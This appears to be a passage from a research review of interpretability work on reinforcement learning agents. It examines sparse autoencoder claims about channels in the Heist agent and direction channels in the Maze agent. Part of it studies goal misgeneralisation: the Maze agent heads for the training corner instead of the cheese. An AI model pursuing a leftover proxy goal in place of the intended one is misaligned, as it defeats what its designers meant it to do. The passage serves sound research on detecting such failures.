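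That conclusion goes too far. By the ordinary definition, a channel that represents four objects at four levels is polysemantic, unless the levels measure a single quantity such as progress through the game. The autoencoders could at most rule out superposition. With 32 channels and four objects, there was already little reason to expect superposition to affect the objects, although the layer also has to represent the maze.

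The autoencoder's design also limits what it could have found. Suppose the blue key, green key, red key and gem produce levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 along a single direction. Each feature computes max(0, *wx* + *b*), which either never falls or never rises as the level *x* increases. A feature that is active for the green key but not the blue key must therefore also be active for the red key and the gem. Only the blue key and the gem could have features of their own, so the autoencoder could not have isolated the green or red key, whether the four levels are separate meanings or steps on one scale.

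The result does count against the possibility that each object has its own combination of channels. An autoencoder would probably have separated those combinations if the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty, it could have copied the 32 channels exactly using 64 of its 128 features, one for the positive part and one for the negative part of each channel. The features would then behave like the channels because they were copies of them. The near-perfect reconstructions are consistent with such copying, and the number of features active at once would show whether it happened.

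The author acknowledges that most successful edits needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The edits therefore show what the weights can do, not what the agent normally does.

Work on language models also shows why failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists polysemantic features and missing concepts among the known limitations of sparse autoencoders. Research cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. Training five autoencoders per layer, as in the Heist study, guards against relying on one unusual result, but all five could still share a limitation.

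The author suggests that an agent with one goal may develop dedicated channels, as the Maze agent did for cheese, while an agent with several goals reuses the same channels. The comparison doesn't isolate the number of goals, because the Maze agent also has skip connections and three times as many convolutional layers. The Heist results also come from a single game and mostly from one checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. Spatial gating appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of particular channels changed. Still, the Heist agent trained on unlimited random levels, and the author didn't find a dedicated channel for each key in its later layers, so diverse training alone doesn't guarantee one channel per object.

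### Channels that represent directions

Some channels consistently represent something other than an object. Many of the Sokoban agent's channels mark future moves, and channel 121 in the Maze agent's last convolutional layer sends the mouse up. The study of channel 121 also found that channel 73 sends the mouse right. The table covers mazes in which channel 73 was strongly active and the mouse stood at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split.

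| Location of the cheese | Path to the cheese leads right | Mouse goes right |
|---|---|---|
| In the 5×5 corner region used in training | 98% | 98% |
| Elsewhere | 33% | 98% |

In the training mazes, "the cheese is to the right" and "go right" are equally good labels for this channel. Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere show that "go right" is correct. Part of the difference between 98% and 33% may come from the distance between the fork and the cheese, which is shorter on average when the cheese is near the corner. The analysis did not control for this distance. The chance that channel 121 indicated the path to the cheese fell steadily as the cheese moved away from the corner.

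Labels were also given to the ten channels that differed most between two mazes that were identical except for the position of one wall. Three of these channels combined two directions. Channel 21, for example, had a total activity of at least 22 when the path led down or left and less than 1 otherwise. In channel 80, high activity seemed to mean left and medium activity perhaps down, which would be another case where a channel's meaning depends on its level of activation. Only channels 121 and 73 were checked on random mazes.

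The direction channels may be this clear partly because of how the game builds its mazes. Every square with two even coordinates is a corridor and every square with two odd coordinates is a wall, so on many squares the mouse can move only up and down or only left and right. The author wondered whether a network trained on less regular mazes would have a channel for "up" at all.

It is also unclear why these channels still point to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The author guesses that the agent first learned to go to the corner, then gradually learned to go to the cheese, and that training ended before the old goal had disappeared. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied over 100 sequences of training tasks and found that goals learned early can persist and influence later ones, which makes this guess more plausible.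 However, the Maze agent was trained on only one task, so it would have had to learn the two goals one after the other within that task.

Agents used the corner as a substitute for the cheese even when the two didn't coincide exactly. Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear during training and found that agents kept doing this until the region was quite large.

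When the mouse heads for the corner, the cheese can still affect its choice. Trim and Grayston made a saliency map for a maze where the mouse was equally far from the cheese and the corner. The map strongly marked the cheese, but the mouse moved away from it, towards the corner. They considered whether the agent treated the corner as a first stop on the way to the cheese. But when they started the mouse in the corner, it had less than a 10% chance of moving left towards the cheese and about a 51% chance of moving down.
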